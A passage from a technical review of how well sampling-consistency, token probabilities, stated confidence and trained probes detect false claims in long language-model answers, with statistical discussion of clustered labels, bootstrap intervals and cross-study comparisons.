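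Fadeeva and colleagues therefore replace sampling with beam search, which builds several answers side by side. At each step it keeps the *M* most probable partial answers and drops the rest, so it ends with *M* different answers *b*₁ to *b*_M. The agreement score weights each by its probability:

score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ η(*b*ᵢ, *y*), where *w*ᵢ = *p*(*b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *p*(*b*ⱼ)

Sampling *M* answers gives a typical error of σ/√*M*, where σ is the standard deviation of agreement across the model's possible answers. Beam search has no random error, but it omits every answer outside its list. The resulting error is the total probability of the omitted answers multiplied by the gap between their average agreement and that of the listed answers. Beam search is more accurate when this error is below σ/√*M*.

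The paper states that ten answers are guaranteed to meet this condition if they cover 84% of the model's probability. That figure assumes the largest possible σ. Without that assumption, the guarantee requires 10/11, or 91%. Only 23% of the trivia answers reached 84%, but beam search can outperform sampling even when the condition isn't guaranteed. Averaged over six short-answer datasets, beam search raised the simplest agreement score's prediction rejection ratio for all six models, by between 0.001 and 0.046. On trivia, it levelled off at about five answers, while sampling improved more gradually.

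Beam search's advantage had almost disappeared for answers of about seven tokens, and Fadeeva and colleagues leave long answers as an open question. The GPT-3 passages in the SelfCheckGPT experiments averaged 185 tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a whole passage would have a probability of about three in a billion, so ten such passages would cover almost none of the total probability. Beam search looks more promising for methods that use short questions about each claim, if the user can see the token probabilities.

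### Claims from the same answer

The number of labelled claims in a test can make its results look more precise than they are, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. In an example from *IUQ*, Llama 3.3 described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect. All 11 claims in the biography were false, including the name of an architectural firm and two awards, so a grader who had checked the first would have learned little from the other ten.

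The SelfCheckGPT data contain the same kind of clustering. Human annotators judged 40% of the sentences to be entirely fabricated, and 32 of the 238 passages were fabricated throughout. If sentences were fabricated independently, a typical eight-sentence passage would have a 0.4⁸ chance of being completely fabricated, which is less than one in a thousand, and there would probably be no such passages in the data.

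A formula for the loss of information follows from adding up variances. Suppose an answer has *k* claims, each label has variance σ², and any two labels from the same answer have correlation ρ. The sum of the labels has variance

*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ² = *k*σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

If the claims were independent, the variance would be *k*σ². The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the actual variance is. With 50 answers of 25 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. The 1,250 labelled claims therefore estimate the model's accuracy about as precisely as 1,250/5.8, or about 216, independent claims would. If 75% of the claims are true, the standard error of that percentage is about 3 points, instead of the 1.2 points that 1,250 independent claims would give.

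Longer answers hardly help, because one answer can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent claims, which is five in this case:

| Answers | Labelled claims per answer | Claims labelled | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 1,250 | 216 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 231 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 431 |
| 250 | 5 | 1,250 | 694 |

Labelling five randomly chosen claims per answer, as in the last row, gives three times as much information as the design in the first row for the same number of labels. But it would be a poor design for within-response AUROC, because many sets of five would contain no false claims.

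The correlation of 0.2 is assumed, but the effect can be this large in practice. Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on benchmarks whose questions come in groups. Accounting for the groups multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading test, 1.88 on a set of mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages, and 3.05 on another reading test. If the groups in each benchmark were equal in size, these ratios would imply correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

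### What 4,759 claims about 50 people are worth

*IUQ* tests GPT-4o on biographies using 4,759 claims from 235 answers about 50 people, with up to five answers per person. A model that knows little about someone is likely to make mistakes in every answer about them, so the claims should be grouped by person, which gives about 95 claims per group. If the correlation within each group is 0.2, the design effect is 19.8, and the 4,759 claims provide about as much information as 240 independent ones.

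The paper gives a correlation of 0.378 between its scores and the labels, with a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.402. The standard formula gives an interval of that width for 4,759 independent claims. With 240 independent claims, the interval would be about 0.26 to 0.48. Even if the correlation between claims about the same person were only 0.05, it would be about 0.32 to 0.43. These figures are rough, because the error in a correlation depends on how both the scores and the labels cluster, but the published interval is almost certainly too narrow.

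Several answers about one person add some information. In an example where question difficulty is uniformly distributed, Miller shows that answering each question *K* times multiplies the variance of the average score by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Five answers per question would cut the variance by 53%, while five times as many questions would cut it by 80%.

### Confidence intervals by resampling prompts

Miller's main formulas are for averages, such as the share of correct answers. AUROC compares pairs of claims, and for complicated statistics like this it is easier to use the bootstrap, which estimates random error by repeatedly resampling the data. It has to resample whole groups. For the 50 people in *IUQ*, the procedure would be:

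1. Draw 50 people at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take every claim from every answer about each person drawn, repeated as often as the person appears.
3. Calculate the AUROC of these claims.
4. Repeat the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

*Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way, using one labelled answer per question. Researchers could add such intervals to finished studies without new answers or labels. Resampling single claims would wrongly treat the 11 false claims about Byrne as 11 separate pieces of evidence.

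The interval reflects both the choice of people and the noise from a limited *m*, because each person has a separate set of sampled responses. It doesn't reflect mistakes that a grader makes consistently. It also assumes that the people resemble a random draw from a larger population, which is hard to defend for *IUQ*'s second test set because the researchers picked its 50 topics by hand.

A rough calculation can estimate how many prompts a study needs. If AUROC is 0.79, 75% of claims are true, each answer has 25 claims and the design effect is 5.8, a standard formula gives AUROC a margin of error of about ±0.06 for 50 answers. Reducing it to ±0.02 takes about 480 answers, close to the 500 biographies per model in Bouchard and colleagues' study. Their AUROC tables have no confidence intervals. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, describes reporting a result without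 an error bar as the usual practice.

### Comparing two methods

The differences between methods are often smaller than 0.02. On biographies, the best graph score was ahead of the best score from comparing claims with whole responses for all five of Bouchard and colleagues' models, but by less than 0.01 each time. Separate confidence intervals for the two methods would overlap almost completely. That wouldn't settle the matter, because both methods score the same claims against the same labels, and a set of people who are hard for one is usually hard for the other. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

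SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × corr × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two methods have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.79, each with a standard error of 0.01. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.02 to 0.04. If they had a correlation of 0.9, it would run from about 0.001 to 0.019, and the first method would be slightly but measurably better. To estimate this interval with the bootstrap, a researcher calculates both AUROCs on every resampled set of people and records the difference. The same approach works for comparing five sampled responses with ten.

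The graph scores won narrowly on all five models, but this is weaker evidence than five independent wins would be, because the models all wrote about the same 500 people. The comparison also takes the best of five graph measures for each model against the best of three alternatives, which gives the graph scores more chances to win by luck.

Sampling fewer responses per prompt allows a test to include more prompts for the same number of generations. With ten sampled responses and an original, 500 prompts take 5,500 generations. With five sampled responses and an original, 5,500 generations cover 916 prompts. If the correlation within answers is 0.2, spreading 12,500 labels over 916 answers instead of 500 would make the confidence interval about a fifth narrower. Using five samples instead of ten would probably lower the measured AUROC by less than 0.01.

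## What the experiments found across models, subjects and rival signals

Researchers have tested consistency scores on long answers since 2023, first sentence by sentence and later claim by claim. The simplest scores have clearly beaten chance at ranking true statements above false ones in biographies, and have beaten it by a smaller margin on other subjects.

### The first studies

Manakul and colleagues had to build their own test set. They used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. To avoid very obscure subjects, they chose from those with the longest opening paragraphs in a Wikipedia dataset. People then labelled all 1,908 sentences as accurate (27%), partly wrong (33%) or entirely fabricated (40%), so 73% contained an error. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and the harsher label counted when they disagreed. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained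 an error had a kappa of 0.75.

The five variants of SelfCheckGPT performed very differently with 20 sampled responses per passage. The table gives each variant's AUPRC for detecting sentences with errors (guessing would score 73) and the correlation between each passage's average score and the human labels.

| Variant | AUPRC | Pearson correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 0.58 |
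| Question answering | 84.3 | 0.61 |
| Word counting | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 0.78 |

The two variants that judge whether a response supports or contradicts a sentence did much better than the others. Even counting rare words worked better than BERTScore.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested claims rather than sentences, applying their question-based form of semantic entropy to biographies. Bouchard and colleagues describe their own best AUROCs, 0.67 to 0.80, as on par with that study's. But they got much weaker results when they asked questions about their own, finer-grained claims.

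Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B in the same year. They used 100 people from the FActScore biographies and 100 subjects of many kinds from PopQA, a question-answering dataset that they adapted by asking for a paragraph of facts. GPT-4-Turbo labelled over 2,000 claims for each combination of model and dataset, using Wikipedia as the reference. With ten responses per subject, the AUROCs were:

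| Model | Biographies: share of supporting responses | Biographies: closeness | PopQA: share of supporting responses | PopQA: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Closeness had a higher AUROC than the simple share in every comparison in this table, by up to 0.06 with five responses. Jiang and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant, but their test is unsound because they calculated both AUROCs on many random resamples of the data and treated the resamples as independent observations. With this method, drawing more resamples can make almost any difference significant.

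Later studies have also mostly not reproduced the advantage of closeness. Bouchard and colleagues found that the best graph measure added less than 0.01. In *IUQ*, closeness raised the average AUROC over six models from 0.833 to 0.841 on biographies but lowered it from 0.723 to 0.714 on other topics. Part of the original gain probably came from breaking ties. With five responses from GPT-3.5, using stated confidence to break ties raised the simple share's AUROC on biographies from 0.835 to 0.870, which is more than half of the gain from using closeness (0.892).

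### Five models and two sets of prompts

Bouchard and colleagues compared more kinds of score on the same claims than any of the earlier studies. The table gives the AUROC for claims, with ten sampled responses per prompt. For the graph and question-based scores, it shows the best member of each family, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results.

| Model | Share true | Entailment | Best graph score | Best question-based score | Stated confidence |
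|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| **Science and geography** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
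| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Claim-response entailment was within 0.01 of the best score in all ten rows, and it is much simpler to compute than the graph scores. It would still put about a quarter of true-false pairs in the wrong order on biographies and nearly a third on the other prompts.

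What was measured in each sampled response mattered more than the graph did. Non-contradiction had a lower AUROC than entailment, by 0.06 to 0.09 on biographies and 0.03 to 0.08 on the other prompts. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat a response that doesn't mention the claim, so a model's failure to repeat a claim seems to be useful evidence against it, even though counting omissions this way penalizes true details such as Tornquist's cello. Some of entailment's advantage may be an artefact of labelling, because a reference article can omit the same minor details.

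Question-based scores were weak. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that stated confidence outperforms them, and it did for all five models on the science and geography prompts. On biographies, however, the best question-based score did better than stated confidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly better for GPT-4o.

Every model's best result was lower for sentences than for claims:

| Score for sentences | Biographies | Science and geography |
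|---|---|---|
| Sentence against whole responses | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Matched sentences | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Questions about sentences | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

Part of the gap may come from the filter for subjective statements, which the researchers applied only to claims. For science and geography sentences, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64, marginally above the 0.63 for entailment, which required sampling ten more answers.

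### Why the figures differ between studies

*IUQ* tests the simplest consistency score, the share of responses that support a claim, as a baseline for its method. The baseline's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 on biographies and from 0.66 to 0.79 on LongFact topics. The table lists these figures with the others for simple consistency scores. Here *m* excludes the response that a claim comes from.

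| Study and prompts | Models | *m* | Judge of support | Grader | Share true | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 100 biographies | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B | 4 or 9 | The model itself | GPT-4-Turbo | About 0.55–0.65 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 100 PopQA subjects | Same three | 4 or 9 | The model itself | GPT-4-Turbo | About 0.55–0.70 | 0.74–0.79 |
| *IUQ*, 50 people | GPT-4o and five open-weight models | 4 | The model itself | GPT-4o | Not given | 0.73–0.90 |
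| *IUQ*, 50 LongFact topics | Same six | 4 | The model itself | GPT-4o | Not given | 0.66–0.79 |
| Bouchard and colleagues, 500 biographies | Five, listed above | 10 | NLI model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65–0.79 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Bouchard and colleagues, 400 science and geography topics | Same five | 10 | NLI model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68–0.74 | 0.67–0.72 |

The shares of false claims for Jiang and colleagues are estimated from the AUPRC values they report. They treat false claims as the positive class, so a score that does about as well as guessing has an AUPRC close to the share of false claims. For GPT-4 on PopQA, one such score had an AUROC of 0.499 and an AUPRC of 0.325, so about a third of the claims were false.

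GPT-4o is the only model that two of these studies share, and its results on biographies are nearly the same, at 0.724 from Bouchard and colleagues and 0.732 in *IUQ*. The close match could be luck, because *IUQ* covered only 50 people and its figure probably has a margin of error of around 0.06. The studies also differ in the number of sampled responses, the judge of support and the grader, and the effects of those differences may have cancelled out.

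The judge of support can change the result a great deal. *IUQ* also includes a frequency score that relies on an NLI model instead of asking the LLM whether each response supports the claim. Both scores use the same basic idea, but their AUROCs on biographies are far apart:

| Model | Support judged by the LLM | Frequency score with an NLI model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.72 |
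| Qwen2 72B | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The two implementations may also differ in other ways. But gaps of 0.07 to 0.24 are larger than most differences between models, so a low AUROC can result from poor assessment of whether the samples support a claim, rather than from uninformative samples.

The studies also test different sets of claims. Bouchard and colleagues score only the claims in the original response. *IUQ* scores the claims in all five responses, so a claim that appears in every response counts five times. Jiang and colleagues merge the claims from five responses and count each distinct claim once. The claim that Tornquist taught in Bergen appears only in sampled responses, so *IUQ* and Jiang and colleagues would include it, but Bouchard and colleagues would not.

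The graders also differ. Unlike Bouchard and colleagues' yes-or-no grader, the one in *IUQ* sees retrieved passages and can also answer "not enough information". *IUQ* describes only two labels, correct and incorrect, and doesn't explain how it counts the third verdict. If it drops claims with that verdict, the remaining false claims would mostly be ones that Wikipedia contradicts, which may be easier or harder to detect than claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

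Comparisons between models are safer within a single study. GPT-4o had the lowest AUROC on biographies in both studies that tested it. It was also the most accurate model in Bouchard and colleagues' data. Labelling errors lower measured AUROC more when most claims are true, so they may have affected GPT-4o's score the most. If the grader mislabelled 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones at random, and the real AUROC was 0.85 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the measured AUROC would be 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for GPT-4o mini. The gap in their data was 0.05, so labelling errors at this rate could explain less than half of it.

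GPT-4o's disadvantage nearly disappeared on the science and geography prompts, where only GPT-4o mini had a higher AUROC for entailment. No model was consistently the easiest to check.

### Biographies and other subjects

All three studies that tested more than one kind of subject got their best results on biographies. Averaged over models, the AUROCs of the simple consistency scores were:

| Study | Biographies | Other subjects |
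|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, ten responses | 0.84 | 0.77 (PopQA), 0.72 (Natural Questions) |
| *IUQ* | 0.83 | 0.72 (LongFact) |
| Bouchard and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.69 (science and geography) |

Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into Google. Jiang and colleagues put their results for this dataset in an appendix because the grader rejected true claims more often than it did on the other two datasets. Those grading errors alone would reduce the AUROC.

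Pooling probably explains part of the advantage of biographies. The people in these tests range from famous to little known, so some biographies are mostly right and others mostly wrong. Telling the two kinds apart is enough to raise pooled AUROC. The science and geography prompts cover only topics with very long Wikipedia articles, and the LongFact topics are also well known, so accuracy may vary less between answers.

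Bouchard and colleagues' results for whole answers fit this explanation. The table shows entailment's AUROC for claims next to the correlation between an answer's average entailment score and its accuracy.

| Model | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Correlation, biographies | Correlation, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
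| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

On science and geography, the scores were much worse at identifying the less accurate answers. The three models with the largest falls in correlation also had the largest falls in AUROC. Five models are too few to establish the link, but within-response AUROC would test it directly. If pooling is the main cause of the fall in AUROC, within-response AUROC should be about the same for both sets of prompts.

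The labels may also be worse for science and geography. Bouchard and colleagues' program downloaded the plain text of each Wikipedia article, which normally leaves out the boxes and tables that often give figures such as an element's melting point or a mountain's height. If a model correctly stated such a figure in every response, the claim would get a high consistency score, but the grader would have to reject it if the figure appeared nowhere in the text. Such errors lower the measured AUROC.

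Answer length is a less convincing explanation. NLI models can struggle with longer texts, and the science and geography answers averaged 132 to 156 words, compared with 80 to 96 for the biographies. But *IUQ* found a similar drop with LLMs judging support, as did Jiang and colleagues.

Bouchard and colleagues found little variation between their results for elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Nerves are the closest of these subjects to medicine, but a result for anatomy covered in long encyclopedia articles may not hold for drug doses or rare diseases. All the results in this comparison come from English text about subjects with Wikipedia articles, and none of the models is newer than 2025.

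### What the rival signals require

A user who wants to know which claims to distrust has alternatives to sampling. They differ in what the user must have before scoring the first claim:

| Signal | Access to the model | Labelled claims or answers | Training | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Text only | None | None | Several more answers, and a check of every claim against each |
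| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the tokens | None | None | Matching each claim to the words that express it |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None | None | Usually one short request per claim |
| Trained stated confidence | The model's weights | Many, which software can label | Several rounds | None, because the model writes its confidence with the claims |
| Trained probe of internal states | Internal states | Yes | A small classifier | Very little |

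The table covers ranking only; choosing a threshold takes labelled examples with any of these signals.

Consistency takes the most computation of the five. When an LLM judges support, most of that computation goes to checking claims, not generating extra answers. In *IUQ*, generating five responses about a subject took about 1,300 tokens on average. Checking every claim in those responses against all five took about 136,000, including the text the judge had to read. An NLI model avoids this LLM use but may be less accurate.

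### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are the natural rival, because sampling draws on the same distribution. *IUQ* compares three scores based on them with simple consistency, using the five open-weight models whose probabilities were available:

| Score | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the words behind the claim | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Highest entropy at any of those words | 0.64 | 0.54 |
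| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Share of supporting responses | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Claim-conditioned probability is meant to fix the main weakness of token probabilities, which is that they mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. It uses the alternatives the model might have written at each important word to try to separate the two. On biographies it was only slightly better than the two simpler scores, and on LongFact it was slightly worse.

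SelfCheckGPT had a narrower lead over GPT-3's own probabilities. The prompt variant's correlation with human judgements of whole passages was 0.78, compared with at most 0.58 for the probability and entropy scores. For users who can't see a model's probabilities, Manakul and colleagues also tried having another model, LLaMA, calculate the probability of GPT-3's text. LLaMA's average token probability gave an AUPRC of 75.4 for detecting sentences with errors, compared with 73.0 for guessing. They suggest that models phrase things differently, so one model can assign low probabilities to ordinary words in another's text.

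Token probabilities also predict accuracy better for some models than for others. Bouchard and colleagues found that, for whole biographies, the length-adjusted probability of the answer correlated with accuracy at 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but at only 0.03 for both Gemini models, which reason before answering by default. Amit and colleagues also found that confidence scores ranked items worse in reasoning models, using matrices and other computed tasks. Average entailment correlated with accuracy at about 0.7 for both Gemini models, so sampling still provided information that the token probabilities did not.

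### Stated confidence

Getting a model's stated confidence only requires asking it a further question. Bouchard and colleagues had models choose from six answers, ranging from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". On biographies, stated confidence had an AUROC 0.10 to 0.17 lower than entailment. The difference was only 0.04 to 0.09 on science and geography, because entailment did worse there while stated confidence changed little.

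How and when the user asks makes a large difference. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of asking. One requested a confidence figure for each claim while the model was splitting the answer into claims. Another asked about each claim separately afterwards. The last, known as P(True), asked ten times whether the claim was true and used the share of "True" answers. On biographies, the AUROCs were:

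| Way of asking | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given while extracting claims | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Confidence given for each claim afterwards | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Share of five responses that support the claim | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Asking the model during extraction takes almost no extra computation, but the answers were nearly useless. P(True) was the best of the three for GPT-4 but much less useful for the other two models. None of the three predicted errors as well as the share of supporting responses, even when that share was calculated from only five responses.

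On Natural Questions, asking GPT-4 about each claim afterwards gave an AUROC of 0.45, so its stated confidence was slightly worse than guessing. This may be partly because the grader often rejected true claims, which would make a model that was rightly confident in them appear overconfident. Measured against the same labels, consistency had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75 for GPT-4.

### Training a model to state its confidence

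Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, tried to make stated confidence more informative through training. In their method, CURE, the model first reasons about what it knows and then lists its claims with a confidence figure for each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples. VeriScore checks each claim in the examples, and a larger Llama model rewrites the confidence figures to match: above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. A round of reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant and checkable.
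2. The model sees pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence figures, and learns to prefer the version whose figures fit the labels better.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. Each claim earns 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, minus a fixed cost of 0.6. Including a claim therefore pays on average only if its chance of being true is above 60%. This stage adjusts only the words of the claims and leaves the confidence figures out of the reward.

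Liu and Wang kept the last two stages separate because a combined reward failed. The combined reward gave each claim *z* + 1 − (*z* − *p*)² − 0.6, where *z* is the claim's label and *p* is the model's stated confidence. As the model's claims became more accurate, it could earn nearly the full reward by always being confident. About 95% of its confidence figures ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true. On FactBench, a benchmark of factual requests, the combined reward gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the separate stages.

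The table compares the trained model's stated confidence with token probabilities from the untrained model. It also includes Qwen3 4B, a second model that Liu and Wang trained in the same way.

| Model and prompts | Token probabilities before training | Stated confidence after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FactBench | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongFact | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 0.69 | 0.68 |
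| Qwen3 4B, FactBench | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B, biographies | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Training helped in five of the six cases. However, the two columns do not cover the same claims, because the trained models write different answers. For Llama, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 46% to 66%. If training removed claims that were easy to recognize as false, the remaining errors would be harder to rank, so the AUROCs may understate the benefit. But VeriScore supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned which claims VeriScore can confirm with a web search rather than which are true.

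Liu and Wang's main results don't include a consistency score, so they don't show which signal is better. After training, their small models had AUROCs about as high as those Bouchard and colleagues got by asking much larger models. These were below the 0.72 to 0.79 for entailment on biographies, although the models, claims and graders all differed. A fair comparison would sample several answers from the trained model and score its claims by both consistency and the model's own confidence figures. The trained model has one clear practical advantage, which is that it needs only a single answer to produce those figures.

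### Probes of internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* includes a probe called SAPLMA, which reads the activations at the last token of the answer. SAPLMA takes little compute to run, but it needs labelled answers to train on. Users who can only send prompts to a model can't use it, because they can't see the activations. The study also includes two methods that use internal states without labels. INSIDE compares activations across several answers, and Attention Score analyses how the model weighs earlier tokens.

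The study tested how well thresholds carry over to new kinds of question, using short answers. The researchers chose a threshold intended to catch a given share of wrong answers on one dataset, then measured the share it really caught on trivia questions. They averaged the gap between the two shares over all possible targets. These are the average gaps for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points:

| Signal | Threshold set on trivia questions | Set on questions typed into Google | Set on school mathematics |
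|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Agreement between answers (degree matrix) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| INSIDE | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29.5 |

Thresholds for the trained probe and the agreement score both transferred well between two sets of factual questions but badly from mathematics to trivia, so the probe's need for labels did not make its threshold noticeably more fragile than the agreement score's. Stated confidence did poorly even when its threshold came from the same dataset, possibly because models tend to use only a few round figures, so a small change in the threshold affects many answers at once.

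These results concern thresholds and give little information about ranking. They also come from short answers, where one set of activations corresponds to one fact. In a biography, a probe would need a separate reading for each claim. In the study, methods designed for short answers could be adapted to long ones but worked less well there. Separately, Santilli and colleagues found that how trained probes ranked against other methods depended heavily on how software labelled answers as correct or incorrect.

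Agreement between answers had a clearer advantage when the prompt influenced the model's confidence. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* added an instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation. This made several signals less reliable, particularly token probabilities for GPT-4o mini, but agreement-based scores were less affected. Typing errors in the prompt had little effect on most methods.

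### Comparison with a reference text

Where a reliable source is available, it is a better guide than repeated answers. Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 sampled responses with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article and ran the same prompt variant again:

| Text compared with the sentence | AUPRC, all errors | AUPRC, major errors only | AUPRC, accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
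|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sampled responses | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 0.78 |
| Opening paragraph from Wikipedia | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 0.86 |

The samples were nearly as good as the single paragraph for finding sentences with any error, but the paragraph was much better at picking out the major errors. A fuller source might have widened the gap, since one paragraph can't cover everything in a longer passage. For a user with access to an encyclopedia article, sampling makes most sense for deciding what to look up first.

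### Combining signals

Consistency and stated confidence produce different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. Jiang and colleagues averaged the two. With five responses per subject, this raised the AUROC on biographies from 0.84 to 0.87 for GPT-3.5, from 0.81 to 0.83 for GPT-4 and from 0.80 to 0.82 for Llama 3. With ten responses, averaging helped less, and GPT-4's result did not improve. The extra signal helps most when there are few responses and many claims have the same score.

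*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* also found that averaging several scores gave a useful improvement. But including a bad signal can make the combined score worse. On Natural Questions, where GPT-4's stated confidence was slightly worse than guessing, adding it to the share of five responses that supported the claim reduced the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.60. A user would need some labelled claims from the same subject to know beforehand whether a combination will help.

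## Why some errors are repeated and some truths are not

Consistency scores can be wrong in two ways that drawing more samples can't fix. In the Tornquist example, the false Oslo claim gets a high score and the true cello claim gets a low one. A different step in the argument from agreement to truth fails in each case.

### The argument in three premises

1. A model repeats what it knows.
2. A model varies what it doesn't know.
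3. The variation concerns truth, not choice of content. If a response lacks a claim, the reason is that the model has no firm information, not that it wrote about something else.

Trusting a claim because the samples agree relies on the second premise, that a guessing model would have given different answers. It also assumes that what the model has learned is true. Low agreement is a reason to distrust a claim if the first and third premises hold, because a model that knew the fact would then have repeated it, although the claim could still be a lucky guess.

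Agreement among sampled responses is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, because the responses all come from one model and one prompt. If the training data or the prompt makes an error likely in one response, it makes the same error likely in the others.

### Whether correct answers agree more

*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) turned the argument into three statistically testable hypotheses. Each compares the correct and incorrect answers to one question. Suppose a model is asked ten times where Tornquist studied, and answers Oslo six times, Copenhagen (the correct answer) three times and Bergen once. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

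| Hypothesis | What it compares | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | Similarity to other answers that are correct | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sim-Separate | Similarity to other answers of the same kind, correct or incorrect | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Sim-Any | Similarity to all other answers | 0.22 | 0.48 |

All three hypotheses predict a higher figure for the correct answers. The first two predictions hold here, even though a consistency score would favor Oslo. The third, Sim-Any, fails, and it is the only one that a user without labels can apply.

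Xiao and colleagues tested the hypotheses on eight datasets: three of questions, two of news articles to summarize, and three of requests to turn into database queries. They generated 30 answers per prompt, five at each of six temperatures. On average, all three hypotheses held on all eight datasets, and Sim-Correct had the largest differences. The evidence was weaker for individual questions. On Natural Questions, they had to pool about five questions per group before Sim-Any reached statistical significance in 60% of the groups. Even this result overstates the evidence, because the test treats all the pairs among the 30 answers as independent, although each answer appears in 29 pairs.

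Part of the result follows from the method. For questions and summaries, Xiao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference, and measured similarity mainly by shared words. Two answers that resemble the reference tend to resemble each other. The database tasks avoid this problem because a query is correct if it returns the right data. The hypotheses held there too, but on two of the three database datasets they held less strongly for a model with extra training on such tasks than for a model given only a few examples. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the extra training may make wrong answers less varied, though the two models also differed in other ways.

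The study supports the argument as a general tendency. It didn't test claims within long answers, and the tendency can hold on average even if many questions are like the one about Oslo.

### Errors that a model repeats

The second premise fails for common misconceptions. The model lacks the correct information, but its answers aren't random, because its training data favors one wrong answer.

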